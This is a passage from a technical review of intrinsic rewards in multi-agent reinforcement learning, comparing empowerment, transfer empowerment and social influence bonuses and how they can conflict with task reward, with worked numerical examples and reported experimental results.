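van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, make this a requirement for any additional reward: once agents have found good policies, it should not harm exploitation. In their 2022 paper, van der Heiden and colleagues say that transfer empowerment "does not interfere with obtaining optimal policies", since action sets can be very narrow as long as the agents would react to a change.

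The argument is sound for the copying game, where the bonus is constant, but in general the bonus can vary. Van der Heiden and colleagues add the empowerment of the next state to the task reward at each step, and this empowerment depends on the agents' state and the receiver's response rule. Agents can raise it by moving to a different state or by changing how they respond, and either change can reduce the task reward.

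Agents that maximise the sum of task reward and a non-negative bonus never give up more task reward than the bonus they receive. With two possible responses, they lose at most 0.693β of task reward per step, or 0.347 at β = 0.5. This limit holds for both kinds of bonus.

### States with more influence and less reward

The partner again copies the sender in the open and moves at random when a wall stands between them, but now both of the sender's moves earn 0.3 more per step behind the wall. If the sender always goes left, its task reward per step is 1 in the open and 1.3 behind the wall. An empowerment bonus with β = 0.5 raises the total in the open to 1.347 and leaves the total behind the wall at 1.3. The sender therefore stays in the open and loses 0.3 in task reward per step for as long as the game lasts.

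The bonus for realised information does better here. With this bonus, the sender can get a total of at most 1.064 in the open, so it goes behind the wall, always goes left and loses no task reward. Because empowerment counts unused options in full, it can draw an agent to a state more strongly than realised information does.

The draw also grows with the number of outcomes. Belikov gives the example of an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to control and responds at once. If one action could set it to any of 16 positions, the agent's empowerment would be 2.77 nats, worth 1.39 per step at β = 0.5, which is more than the whole task reward in the copying game. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this and suggests changing the environment. Each action could use up energy, and an agent low on energy could lose precise control and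 have to leave the switch to recharge. Other agents may also disturb it or compete for the switch. But Belikov notes that this fails if the others are regular or submissive, since empowerment can then remain high. A reliable copier is regular in this way, so the sender can control it much like a switch.

Whether this distortion occurs depends partly on where the task's goal is. Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment lie at the centre of the region an agent can reach. The centre is a good place to wait for an unknown task, but a poor place to stay if the task is known and its goal is at the edge. In a small grid world studied by Leibfried and colleagues, the goal is in the lower left, but with no task reward the highest values are in the upper right, where the agent can reach many other cells, and the lowest are near corners and dead ends. They acknowledge that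 a task may give high rewards in states of low empowerment, so that the two signals partly conflict. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the same preference for regions of high control as a tendency to seek power.

A designer can remove this distortion by rewarding changes in empowerment instead of its level. Let the bonus for going from state s to s′ be β [γE(s′) − E(s)], where γ is the agent's per-step discount factor. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave only −βE(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. As long as the receiver's response rule is fixed, this term is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best. If the receiver is also learning, the term depends on its response rule and would reward it for being unresponsive at the start.

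### Receivers that react when they should not

The second distortion arises even if the agents never move to another state. Suppose the receiver should always go left, whatever the sender does. The sender should also go left, but it goes right by mistake at rate ε. The receiver loses reward c each time it copies such a mistake, so a receiver that always copies the sender loses εc per step on average compared with one that ignores the sender and always goes left.

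Transfer empowerment gives the receiver a bonus of 0.693β for copying the sender and none for ignoring it, so copying is better whenever εc is less than 0.693β. With an error rate of 1% and a penalty of 10 per wrong reaction, copying loses 0.1 of task reward per step. At β = 0.5 the bonus is 0.347, which leaves a net gain of 0.247, and the receiver would keep copying until the penalty reached about 35. A bonus for realised information would not have this effect. The sender's errors carry only 0.056 nats, so that bonus would be 0.028, less than the 0.1 lost by copying, and the receiver would ignore the sender.

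A compromise does not help the receiver. If it followed half of the moves to the right, it would halve the loss to 0.05, but the capacity would fall to 0.223 nats and the bonus to 0.112, leaving a net gain of only 0.062. This is because capacity is a convex function of the response rule, so a blend of two rules has at most the average of their capacities.

The receiver might instead react in a way that loses less task reward. If it could stand still after a move to the right, for a penalty of 0.1 instead of 10, the capacity would still be 0.693 nats and the loss only 0.001 per step. Van der Heiden and colleagues note that empowerment does not measure what a reaction looks like or whether it is good, and they expect the task reward to select reactions that also solve the problem. The task reward can favour the reaction that loses the least, but it cannot make the receiver ignore the sender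 unless even that reaction loses more task reward than the bonus adds.

Their training procedure produces this distortion quite directly. Besides rewarding the agents for reaching empowered states, it changes the receiver's policy along the gradient of the information that the hypothetical policy would transmit to the receiver. The 2020 paper also tests *joint empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from all agents' actions to the environment's next state. In that version, the algorithm does not separately train the policies to react, so they can raise the bonus only through the states they reach.

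One can defend some unnecessary reactions as protection against the overfitting that van der Heiden and colleagues want to prevent, since the partner may later have a good reason to go right. Whether this protection justifies losing 0.1 task reward per step depends on how likely the partner is to have such a reason and how much is at stake, and the capacity calculation includes neither.

### Lowering the bonus over time

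The simplest remedy is to reduce β once the agents have learned something useful. When the reward is for realised information and the partner copies exactly, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the task loss from 0.119 to 0.018. Van der Heiden and colleagues say that such a bonus may need regularisation once agents have found a good strategy. Leibfried and colleagues say the most promising direction for future work is schedules that shift the balance between reward and empowerment.

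In its first experiment, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* instead gradually raised the weight of the influence reward over the first 20 to 350 million steps, so any pull away from the best task policy would have been strongest late in training. The paper mentions the need to tune the trade-off between the two rewards and warns that an agent may influence another in uncooperative ways.

For empowerment, reducing β removes both distortions but has a drawback. The sender in the wall example goes behind the wall once β is below 0.433, and the receiver in the error example stops copying once β is below 0.144. But if the sender never errs, the bonus may be the only reason to preserve the receiver's reactions, and that reason vanishes as β goes to zero.

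### Rewarding only influence that helps

A schedule reduces the reward for helpful and harmful influence alike. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by their results. Its motivating example is Wildlife Rescue, in which two agents each go to one of three animals and receive a joint reward.

| | Second agent rescues A | Second agent rescues B | Second agent rescues C |
|---|---|---|---|
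| First agent rescues A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent rescues B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent rescues C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents should go to A. If both are going to C, one can improve the result by switching to B, and the other can then follow. If both are going to B, switching to A alone gives a reward of −30. A pair that always meets at B is as well coordinated as one that always meets at A, so rewarding coordination for its own sake makes it harder to leave B. Li and colleagues trained two existing methods that maximise mutual information, and both settled on rescuing B or C more often than PMIC did. By these methods' information measures, the agents' behaviour could be more strongly correlated when they rescued B or C than when they rescued A.

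PMIC keeps two stores of past episodes. It puts an episode in the positive store if its return beats both the recent average and the return of the worst episode already there, and in the negative store otherwise. One neural network learns a lower bound on mutual information from the good episodes, and another learns an upper bound from the bad ones. The agents' reward at each step is the task reward plus α times the lower-bound estimate minus β times the upper-bound estimate. This rewards the agents for behaving as they did in the good episodes and penalizes them for behaving as they did in the bad ones.

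Li and colleagues report higher returns than the competing methods in six particle-world tasks and two robot-control tasks, each run with ten random seeds. They also report improvements over a strong baseline on six StarCraft maps. Two of their tests isolate the mechanism. In one, new agents learned to rescue C after the first network was trained only on episodes in which both agents rescued C. In the other, a policy stuck on an inferior rescue earned more reward once they began to penalise its information, after two million steps. They say that the results depend heavily on α and β, and that they have no proof of convergence.

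PMIC uses I(s; u), the mutual information between the state of the whole environment and the joint action u of all agents, rather than the information between sender and receiver. I(s; u) is high when the agents act differently in different states and predictably within each one. The copying game has only one state, so I(s; u) is zero for every p and would not reward the sender for moving away from left. PMIC's success is therefore good evidence that rewards for coordination can keep agents stuck in a bad joint habit, but weaker evidence about whether sorting episodes would resolve the conflict between influence and a narrow policy.

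### Judging influence step by step

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that PMIC's labels are too coarse, because a good episode can contain harmful influence and a bad one helpful influence. Their method judges each step by using a learned model to predict how the teammates' next few states would differ if the agent's action were replaced with alternatives drawn from all the valid actions. It then multiplies this difference by a gate between 0 and 1, which opens when the team's task result is better than expected and closes when it is worse.

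In the copying game, this would remove the pull in two ways. First, the alternatives do not come from the sender's own policy, so a common action scores as highly as a rare one. In either case, the other move would have changed what the partner did. Second, a move to the right gives a worse result than expected, so the gate reduces its reward.

On six StarCraft maps, with five seeds each, MAGIC won 86.0% of games on average, PMIC 69.4% and the underlying algorithm without any influence reward 73.3%. PMIC did worse than the plain algorithm on five of the six maps. This does not fit well with the earlier results, but Li and colleagues had built PMIC on a different algorithm and warned that it needs tuning for each environment. The gate accounts for only part of MAGIC's advantage. On three of the maps, the plain algorithm won 75.6% of games on average, ungated influence 84.4% and gated influence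 88.8%. So even without the gate, the influence reward improved coordination on these maps by enough to outweigh any effort it misdirected. In a predator-and-prey task, removing the gate lowered the return from 57.6 to 47.3.

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an agent's influence on a partner by the reward the partner then receives. This version had the highest return of those compared, ahead of a reward for influence alone, but the tests used one small environment and three seeds. The product also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the agents in the copying game share a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, the 4.6 nats for a rare move to the right are multiplied by 0, which removes the incentive to make that move. Adding 1 to every reward restores the incentive, even though the task is unchanged. MAGIC's gate avoids this problem because it compares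 results with what the team expected.

In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) present the most recent variant, for teams whose opponents change strategy between games. They observe that influence alone can emphasise changes that affect the opponent without improving the team's performance, so they also measure how sensitive the team's expected reward is to each state feature the agents can change. Because they use the absolute size of this sensitivity, the score identifies which features matter to the task but not whether a particular change is an improvement.

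### Two objectives called empowerment

A designer who chooses an "empowerment" bonus to avoid the conflict with exploitation may not get what the name suggests. Leibfried and colleagues set out two ways of combining empowerment with task reward. In the first, which they call *empowered actor-critic*, the agent's reward at each step is

αR + β ln [ p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s) ],

where R is the task reward, π is the policy that the agent follows and p is the probability of the action given its outcome under that policy. The average of the second part is the realised information. This is the objective whose solution reduces to exp(Δ/β) in the copying game when α is 1, so it keeps the conflict in full. It yields the capacity only if one removes the task reward and ignores the future.

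Their second method, *actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment*, trains a separate policy only to maximize information and uses it to calculate a bonus for each state. The task policy does not have to vary its actions to receive this bonus, so in the copying game it would always go left. The bonus can still lead it to states where it has more influence but receives less reward.

Leibfried and colleagues tested both on simulated robots, with ten seeds per run. Each improved early learning in some tasks, but by the end neither consistently outperformed soft actor-critic, a standard method. They suggest that reward and empowerment may partly conflict. The experiment cannot show which conflict was responsible. Soft actor-critic also rewards action entropy, and so gives up some task reward for variety, which means it is not a neutral baseline.

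Other authors also use "empowerment" loosely. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* calls its reward a "social form of empowerment", although the reward averages to realised information. Belikov uses "empowerment maximisation" for training a policy both to reach states of high capacity and to use nearly all of that capacity. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes skill discovery under empowerment. In skill discovery, an agent receives a random label and is rewarded for behaving so differently for each label that an observer could recover the label from its behaviour. The agent has to carry out the different behaviours to earn this reward.

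An objective's formula is a more reliable guide than its name to whether it rewards an agent for varying its actions. Most of these objectives contain a logarithm like the one above, with a distribution over actions in the denominator. If the agent also uses that distribution to perform its task, the bonus rewards it for varying its actions. But if the distribution is separate, like the hypothetical policy ω, the agent can perform its task with a single action and still receive the bonus.

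## Social influence rewards in the Cleanup and Harvest games

In the copying game, left is always the better move, so the sender can transmit information only by giving up task reward. It can transmit information without giving up reward when the best move depends on something it can see but its partner cannot. A sender following its best policy then acts differently at different times, and its partner can learn from each action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues describe an agent that behaves this way in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

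### Calculating the reward

The sender's reward at each step is αe + βc, where e is the task reward and c is the influence reward. The sender's action is a, the partner's action is b, and v is everything else the partner's policy depends on, namely its view of the game and its memory of earlier steps. In the basic version, the sender acts first and the partner's neural network receives a as an input. Calculating c takes four steps.

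1. Record the partner's action probabilities after the sender's real action, p(b | a, v).
2. Replace a with other actions a′ that the sender could have taken, keep v the same, and run the partner's network again to get p(b | a′, v).
3. Average the results, weighting each simulated action by its probability: p(b | v) = Σ p(a′ | v) p(b | a′, v).
4. Give the sender the divergence of the recorded probabilities from this average: c = Σ p(b | a, v) ln [ p(b | a, v) / p(b | v) ].

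With several partners, the sender receives the sum of the divergences.

Suppose a partner cannot see a patch where apples grow. It heads for the patch 90% of the time after seeing the sender move and 10% of the time after seeing it stand still. Among all the situations that look the same to the partner, the sender moves in one out of ten. On average, the partner then heads for the patch 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. When the sender moves, it earns

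c = 0.9 ln (0.9/0.18) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.82) = 1.238 nats,

and when it stands still it earns 0.025 nats. The average is 0.1 × 1.238 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.146 nats, which is the mutual information between the two actions given v. Jaques and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by averaging the divergence over the actions that the sender takes.

The calculation does not maximise over action distributions, so this "social form of empowerment" is not a capacity. The channel in this example has a capacity of 0.368 nats, which the sender could reach only by moving half the time. Jaques and colleagues also leave out the maximisation in their supplement, where they describe empowerment as a reward for high mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state. They note that the learning dynamics determine whether a trained policy approximates the mutual information. They reward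 the divergence for each action instead of the average so that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions had influence.

In the first experiment, the best setting for Harvest replaced this divergence with the logarithm for the single action that the partner took, ln [ p(b | a, v) / p(b | v) ], which also averages to the mutual information. The best setting for Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure that cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and does not average to the mutual information. The ln 2 limit affects the conflict with task reward because a very rare action can no longer earn an unlimited bonus. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence and β = 0.5, the sender in the copying game would do best by always going left.

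### Two games and three experiments

Cleanup and Harvest are sequential social dilemmas, games in which each agent can gain in the short run by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Five agents, each with a limited view of the map, get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so agents that pick every apple in a patch destroy it. Agents can also fire a beam that reduces their own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

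Jaques and colleagues used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train both the influence agents and the agents they were compared with.

In the first experiment, some agents (the influencers) received the influence reward and the others served as their partners. The partners could see the influencers' actions even when the influencers were outside their view. A second comparison group had this extra visibility but no influence reward. Visibility alone raised collective reward, and the influence reward eventually raised it significantly further in both games.

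In the second experiment, every agent also sent a symbol at each step, which the other agents received at the next step. The best settings used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbol, while task reward alone trained the agents' movements. The comparison agents had the same message channel and learned from task reward only.

In the third experiment, agents did not need access to their partners' networks. Each agent learned a model of how the others would act next and used it to simulate their responses. Agents received an influence reward only for partners within their view, because their predictions about those partners were more accurate. The comparison agents learned the same kind of model but received no influence reward.

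The supplement gives the final collective reward for each version, along with the results of inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C alone | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
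| Influence with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence versions beat A3C in both games. Jaques and colleagues say their agents also surpass the earlier method. At least one version does in each game, but no version does in both. The learned model gave the best result in Cleanup and the worst of the three in Harvest.

The researchers report each result for the best hyperparameter setting they found, run with five random seeds. The influence agents had more settings to tune than the baselines, which gave them more chances of a lucky result, but their advantage remained when the researchers plotted the five best settings for each method. They left out any Harvest run in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score very highly because one fewer agent is depleting the patches. They also multiplied collective reward by a measure of equality, and the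 influence agents still scored higher. This check was useful because agents trained directly on collective reward earned very high totals but shared them unequally. In every Cleanup run where these agents totaled more than 20, at least one agent scored zero or below.

In the first experiment, the best runs in both games raised the influence weight β to its full value over what appears to be 140 million steps. Jaques and colleagues report that this gradual increase sometimes delayed the improvement slightly. It also let agents learn something about collecting apples while the influence reward still had little weight, but no comparison isolates the effect of the schedule.

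The best weights on the influence reward were 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest when the agents influenced each other through their actions, and 2.752 and 4.825 when they used messages. In Cleanup, the best message policy received no task reward. The weights were probably higher for messages partly because sending a different symbol loses the sender no task reward, whereas moving differently can mean missing an apple. A separate message channel avoids much of the conflict in the copying game, because the sender can vary its symbols without changing its movements. The listener learns only from task reward, so it has no lasting reason to react to symbols that the sender chooses at random.

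### The agent that moved only for apples

Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring agents to find out how influence had helped. In one Cleanup run, only one agent received the influence reward. The others wandered at random while they waited for apples to appear. The influencer crossed the map only when going after an apple, and otherwise stood still. In one moment of high influence, it set off towards an apple that a nearby agent could not see, and the nearby agent's action probabilities changed. In another, it stayed away from the apple patch, so an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown. Jaques and colleagues describe the influencer's movements as a binary code for whether apples are present, and compare them to the waggle dance of bees.

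The task rewards the agent for going after apples when they exist, and the agent loses little reward by standing still at other times, because wandering earns nothing. It could have cleaned the river instead, but from the description it seems to have left that to the others. Its policy can therefore be deterministic, with one action for each thing it sees, and still transmit information. The entropy ceiling still applies, but the relevant entropy is that of the sender's action given the partner's view. If apples are present in one out of ten situations that look alike to the partner, this entropy is 0.325 nats, whereas the entropy of the same action given the full state of the game is 0.

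Here more randomness would make the sender less informative. Suppose apples are present half the time and the sender moves exactly when they are. Its movement then carries 1 bit of information about the apples. If it also moved half the time when there were none, apples would be present only two-thirds of the times it moved, and the information would fall to 0.311 bits. A partner seeking apples would have less reason to follow it. The influence reward can thus favour a less random policy, the reverse of its effect in the copying game.

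The exception holds only while the partner lacks the information. Once the partner can also see the apple patch, it can predict what the sender will do, and the sender's usual action earns no influence reward. An unexpected action could still earn some, but with the best Cleanup settings it would earn at most 0.146 × 0.693 = 0.101 for each partner, or about 0.4 for all four, compared with 1 for an apple. This incentive may still matter because the agents discount future reward by only 1% per step. Reaching an apple one step later therefore loses only 0.01, unless another agent takes it first.

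### Whose view the calculation uses

The apple-signalling agent's reward depends on the weights in step 3. The formula in Jaques and colleagues' main text weights each simulated action by its probability given the partner's view. One version of their supplement conditions this probability on the partner's memory as well as its view. Another refers only to "all relevant" background variables, which could include what the sender sees.

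In the basic version, the partner's view and memory are enough to rule out confounding because they cover everything the partner responds to other than the sender's action. But the sender's policy network gives probabilities that depend on the sender's own view, so getting the probabilities the formula requires means averaging over everything the sender might be seeing. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) writes out an average of this kind for a related reward, summing over the states the first agent could be in and the actions it would take in each.

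The table shows the difference for the partner that follows the sender's movements 90% of the time, when the sender moves only for apples and apples are present in one situation out of ten.

| Weights for simulated actions | Reward for moving (nats) | Reward for standing still (nats) | Average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's action probabilities given the partner's view | 1.238 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
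| Sender's action probabilities given its own view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

If the weights come from the sender's own view, it gets no reward, because the simulated average contains only the action it was certain to take. Equal weights give it the same reward for either action, and the average reward then equals the channel's capacity, but only because this channel is symmetrical. In general, if m(b) is the average partner behaviour under some other set of weights, the expected reward is the mutual information plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(b | v) from m(b). The expected reward therefore equals the mutual information only if the weights match how often the sender takes each action, given v.

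The recorded behaviour fits the formula in the main text. The influencer had high influence when it went after an apple that its partner could not see. If it was 99% likely to do this given its own view, weights based on that view would have given it a reward of only about 0.0003 nats. Equal weights would also have produced a substantial reward, so the recording does not rule them out.

In the third experiment, however, each agent predicts its partner's next action from its own view, because it has no access to the partner's. If the agent also weights the simulated actions by its policy's probabilities given that view, a deterministic policy earns no influence reward, no matter how much the partner learns from the agent's actions. To earn any, the agent must vary its actions in situations that look the same to it, which again conflicts with exploitation. The learned-model agents still achieved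 the highest reward in Cleanup, so this conflict may have had little effect, or the experiment's other changes may have outweighed it.

### Listeners that are free to ignore the sender

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, but it happened to be helpful in a small test they designed. One agent could either release another from a box or collect unlimited apples. Agents without the influence reward never opened the box once their policy had settled. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, because a partner that can move reacts in more ways than one that cannot. An agent that could lock others in would need a separate test.

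They argue that messages are safer. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message, and its movements are trained on task reward alone, so it should change its action only if the message helps it earn more reward. A sender can therefore influence it only by providing useful information.

They offer two main findings in support. First, influence was above its mean in fewer than 10% of time steps, which they attribute to listeners attending to a sender only when this benefits them. The way the reward is calculated can produce a similar pattern on its own. In the apple example, the partner responds equally reliably to both signals, yet the reward exceeds its mean only in the one step out of ten when the sender moves. Second, they found strong coordination between symbols and actions when they analyzed only steps with at least average influence. Some increase in coordination is expected, because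 those are the steps at which messages changed actions the most.

Second, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more task reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Useful messages would produce this pattern, but so could settings that train agents well, by raising both their responsiveness and their reward. Blocking or scrambling the messages of trained agents would test more directly whether the messages are useful.

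The argument also depends on the listener having time to learn. Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents meet repeatedly, so a sender that lies loses its influence, and that this may not hold in a single encounter. The listener's freedom to ignore messages also protects it from useless information more than from coercion. A listener that gives way after an accurate warning, to avoid a fine of 50, is acting in its own interest, but it would have been better off without the sender.

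In games with hidden roles, a reward for influence can encourage players to work against each other as well as to cooperate. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a reward that a language model earns when its messages move other players' decisions in an intended direction. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. A model on the good side earns the reward when others follow it in voting out a wolf, while a model playing a wolf earns it when good players suspect each other. Listeners can ignore any message, but they do not know which senders share their interests.

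### Attempts to reproduce the results

Jaques also helped release the two games as open-source code, in *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019). The code includes an option to train agents with a learned model of the other agents. Its documentation gives results for a different learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), with untuned settings, and lists A3C as untested.

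*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020), a thesis, tested a combination of curiosity and empowerment rewards in both games. Using PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards significantly changed the results, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk limits both findings to untuned settings. The original experiments used another algorithm and an extensive search for good settings, so these findings do not contradict them, but they suggest that the benefit is not easy to obtain without that search.

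Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, tried the social influence reward on two tasks where agents receive no reward until they succeed. In the first, two agents must push a heavy box to a wall, and it moves only if both push in the same direction at once. Agents trained with the social influence reward averaged 86.67 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 65.81. In the second, both agents must reach a particular room by using switches that open its door, and agents trained with the social influence reward succeeded 25% of the time. Fayad and Ibrahim's own method scored 146.66 on the first task and succeeded 68% of the time on the second.

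### Later influence rewards

The weak results on the box task may be partly because changing a partner's action is only a step towards moving the box. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* instead rewards an agent for affecting how its partner's state changes. Its information measure compares predictions of the partner's next state from both agents' states and actions with predictions from the partner's state and action alone. The sender's private information therefore still counts, and a deterministic sender can earn the reward. In Fayad and Ibrahim's comparison, this method did slightly worse than social influence on the box task (75.09) and better on the room task (46%).

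Like Kölle and colleagues, Fayad and Ibrahim try to reward only influence that benefits the partners. They estimate the gap between the partners' expected returns and their learning targets after the influencer repeats an action, and train the influencer to reduce it. They interpret a small gap as progress towards the partners' goals. However, the gap is also small when a partner does badly and correctly expects to, so the influencer still needs its task reward to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

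*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) adds a reward for being influenced. Each agent is rewarded for the information its actions carry about what the other does next, plus the information the other's behaviour carries about its own next actions. Jaques and colleagues had tried a similar reward for the influenced agent in their first experiment, where it sometimes helped and was part of the best setting for Cleanup. A partner with this reward has less reason to ignore the sender, because it gains from reacting even when reacting does not help with the task. Both parts of the reward are realised information, so they also encourage both agents to keep varying their actions. The paper estimates the information from counts of past events and adds a small constant to every count so that very rare events do not affect the reward too much.

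Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, move furthest from the original idea. They reward a team for its joint influence on features of the environment, such as the position of a box, and do not measure the effect on partners' actions. For each feature, they take the size of the change that a learned model predicts after the team's joint action. For each agent, they subtract the average change that would follow if that agent acted at random while the others' actions stayed the same, and then add up the differences.

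Suppose a box moves one cell only when both agents push right, and each agent has five possible actions. When both push, if either agent's action were replaced with a random one, the box would move only one time in five. Each agent therefore contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The agents earn this on every joint push, even if they always push. If the simulated actions came from the agents' own policies, and those policies always pushed, the total would be 0.

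Two further parts direct the influence. The first multiplies the reward by a running total of recent influence on the same feature, with a minimum multiplier of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, three successive joint pushes would earn 1.6, 2.56 and 5.09, and this growth encourages both agents to keep working on one box. The second gives more weight to features that have varied little so far. A heavy box seldom moves, so it gets more weight than the agents' positions, which change all the time.

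Park and colleagues tested the method on a task with two agents and two boxes, where the team earns 100 if either box reaches a wall. Only the complete method solved it. Versions missing either of its two parts failed, as did an earlier method that rewards influence on the same box positions. This is good evidence that tasks with sparse rewards can require agents to concentrate their influence as well as have it. But the reward depends on the size of a change and not its direction, so agents could also earn it by pushing a box back and forth. The weighting limits this somewhat by giving less weight to boxes that move often.

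*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) returns to capacity as its measure. Its agents maximise control over their own future states and treat the other agents as structured interference. A designer can make an agent egoistic or altruistic by choosing whose empowerment it maximises. The social influence reward does not offer this choice, because it counts any effect on another agent whether or not anyone benefits. The same measure of capacity could in principle cover influence over other agents, but the paper leaves this for future work.

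## Transfer empowerment in speaker and listener tasks

A sender receives the social influence reward for changing what its partner does. Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted a partner that would react to a change in the sender's behaviour, even if that change never happens. They tested this mainly on a task in which two agents must agree on the meaning of a few symbols.

The task comes from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017). A speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and sends one symbol per step. A listener sees three coloured landmarks but does not know which is the target, and earns more reward the closer it gets to it. Standard learning methods failed, even though the speaker only has to pass on what it sees. The listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks, and with one method, DDPG,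 the speaker always sent the same symbol. Neither agent could easily fix this alone, because a new symbol has no effect on a listener that ignores symbols, and a listener gains nothing by attending to a symbol that never changes.

Lowe and colleagues proposed MADDPG, which uses *centralised training*. During training, each agent's critic, a network that predicts that agent's return, uses the observations and actions of all the agents. When they play, each agent acts only on its own observations. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% with DDPG, in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's own data.

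According to van der Heiden and colleagues, centralised training can produce agents that expect their partners to act in a certain way instead of reacting to what those partners do. The code page for their 2022 paper, tessavdheiden's *social_empowerment*, describes three agents that have to cover three landmarks. Agents that train together may settle on a fixed rule in which one always goes to the red landmark, another to the green and the third to the blue, but this rule fails if one of them does something else.

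### The definition and the case for it

Transfer empowerment from a sender k to a receiver j is

E(s) = max over ω of I(Aʲ at step t + 1; Aᵏ at step t | s),

where Aᵏ is the sender's action, Aʲ is the receiver's next action, and ω is the hypothetical policy for the sender. It can be high even if the speaker sends "right" for a whole episode, provided the listener would have turned left on receiving a different symbol. This is why van der Heiden and colleagues see no conflict between the reward and a narrow policy.

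The goal in the 2020 paper is for agents that train together to adapt quickly when a training partner changes its policy. This is narrower than cooperating with agents they haven't trained with.

### Estimating capacity with a decoder

The channel in the copying game is a small table, but in the speaker task, positions are continuous and the listener's response rule is a neural network that changes with every update. The method therefore relies on an estimate from *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), which uses an earlier bound by Barber and Agakov.

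Mutual information is H(A | s) − H(A | B, s), where A is now the speaker's symbol and B is the listener's next action. The second term depends on p(a | b, s), the true probability of each symbol given the listener's reaction, which nobody knows. The method replaces it with a *decoder* q(a | b, s), a neural network that guesses the symbol from the reaction. This splits the information into two parts:

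I(A; B | s) = E[ ln q(a | b, s) − ln ω(a | s) ] + E[ KL( p(a | b, s) ‖ q(a | b, s) ) ].

E is an average over symbols and reactions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since the divergence is never negative, the first part is a *variational lower bound* on the information, and it equals the information when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. One can estimate this bound from samples alone, without calculating the probability of any outcome. Belikov adds that guessing the action from the result is more practical than the reverse, because usually only a few actions could have caused a given change, while many different results may be possible.

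Training in the 2022 paper repeats the following steps.

1. The agents play with their real policies and store what happens.
2. A transition model learns from the stored steps to predict the next observations from the current observations and actions.
3. The algorithm draws a symbol from ω instead of from the speaker's real policy. The transition model predicts what the agents would observe next, and the listener's policy chooses a reaction.
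4. The decoder guesses the symbol. The average of ln q − ln ω over many draws is the estimate of transfer empowerment.
5. The algorithm adds this estimate to the task reward when it trains the critic, and the policies learn to choose actions with a higher predicted return.
6. It also adjusts ω, the decoder and the listener's policy directly, along the gradient of the estimate.

Step 5 leads the agents to states where one can influence the other, while step 6 changes the listener's response rule. The gradient runs from the decoder's guess back through the listener's action to its policy weights, so the listener learns to react in ways that make the symbols easier to tell apart. ω also shifts towards symbols that the decoder recognises.

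Mohamed and Rezende checked the estimate against the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in rooms with at most 400 states, using five-step action sequences. In a two-room world, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90, and both were highest near the doors. This agreement was enough for their agents, which only had to find the place with the highest value. Van der Heiden and colleagues add the unweighted estimate to a task reward, so errors in its size matter too. The rooms also stayed the same while the networks learned, whereas the listener keeps changing.

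### A decoder that can read the message

In the derivation above, the decoder sees only the current state and the listener's reaction. The formula that van der Heiden and colleagues give for training also shows it the agents' next observations. But the listener's next observation contains the speaker's symbol, so a good decoder can read the symbol there and disregard what the listener does. The reaction adds nothing, because it depends on the symbol only through that same observation:

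I(A; O′, B | o) = I(A; O′ | o) + I(A; B | O′, o) = I(A; O′ | o),

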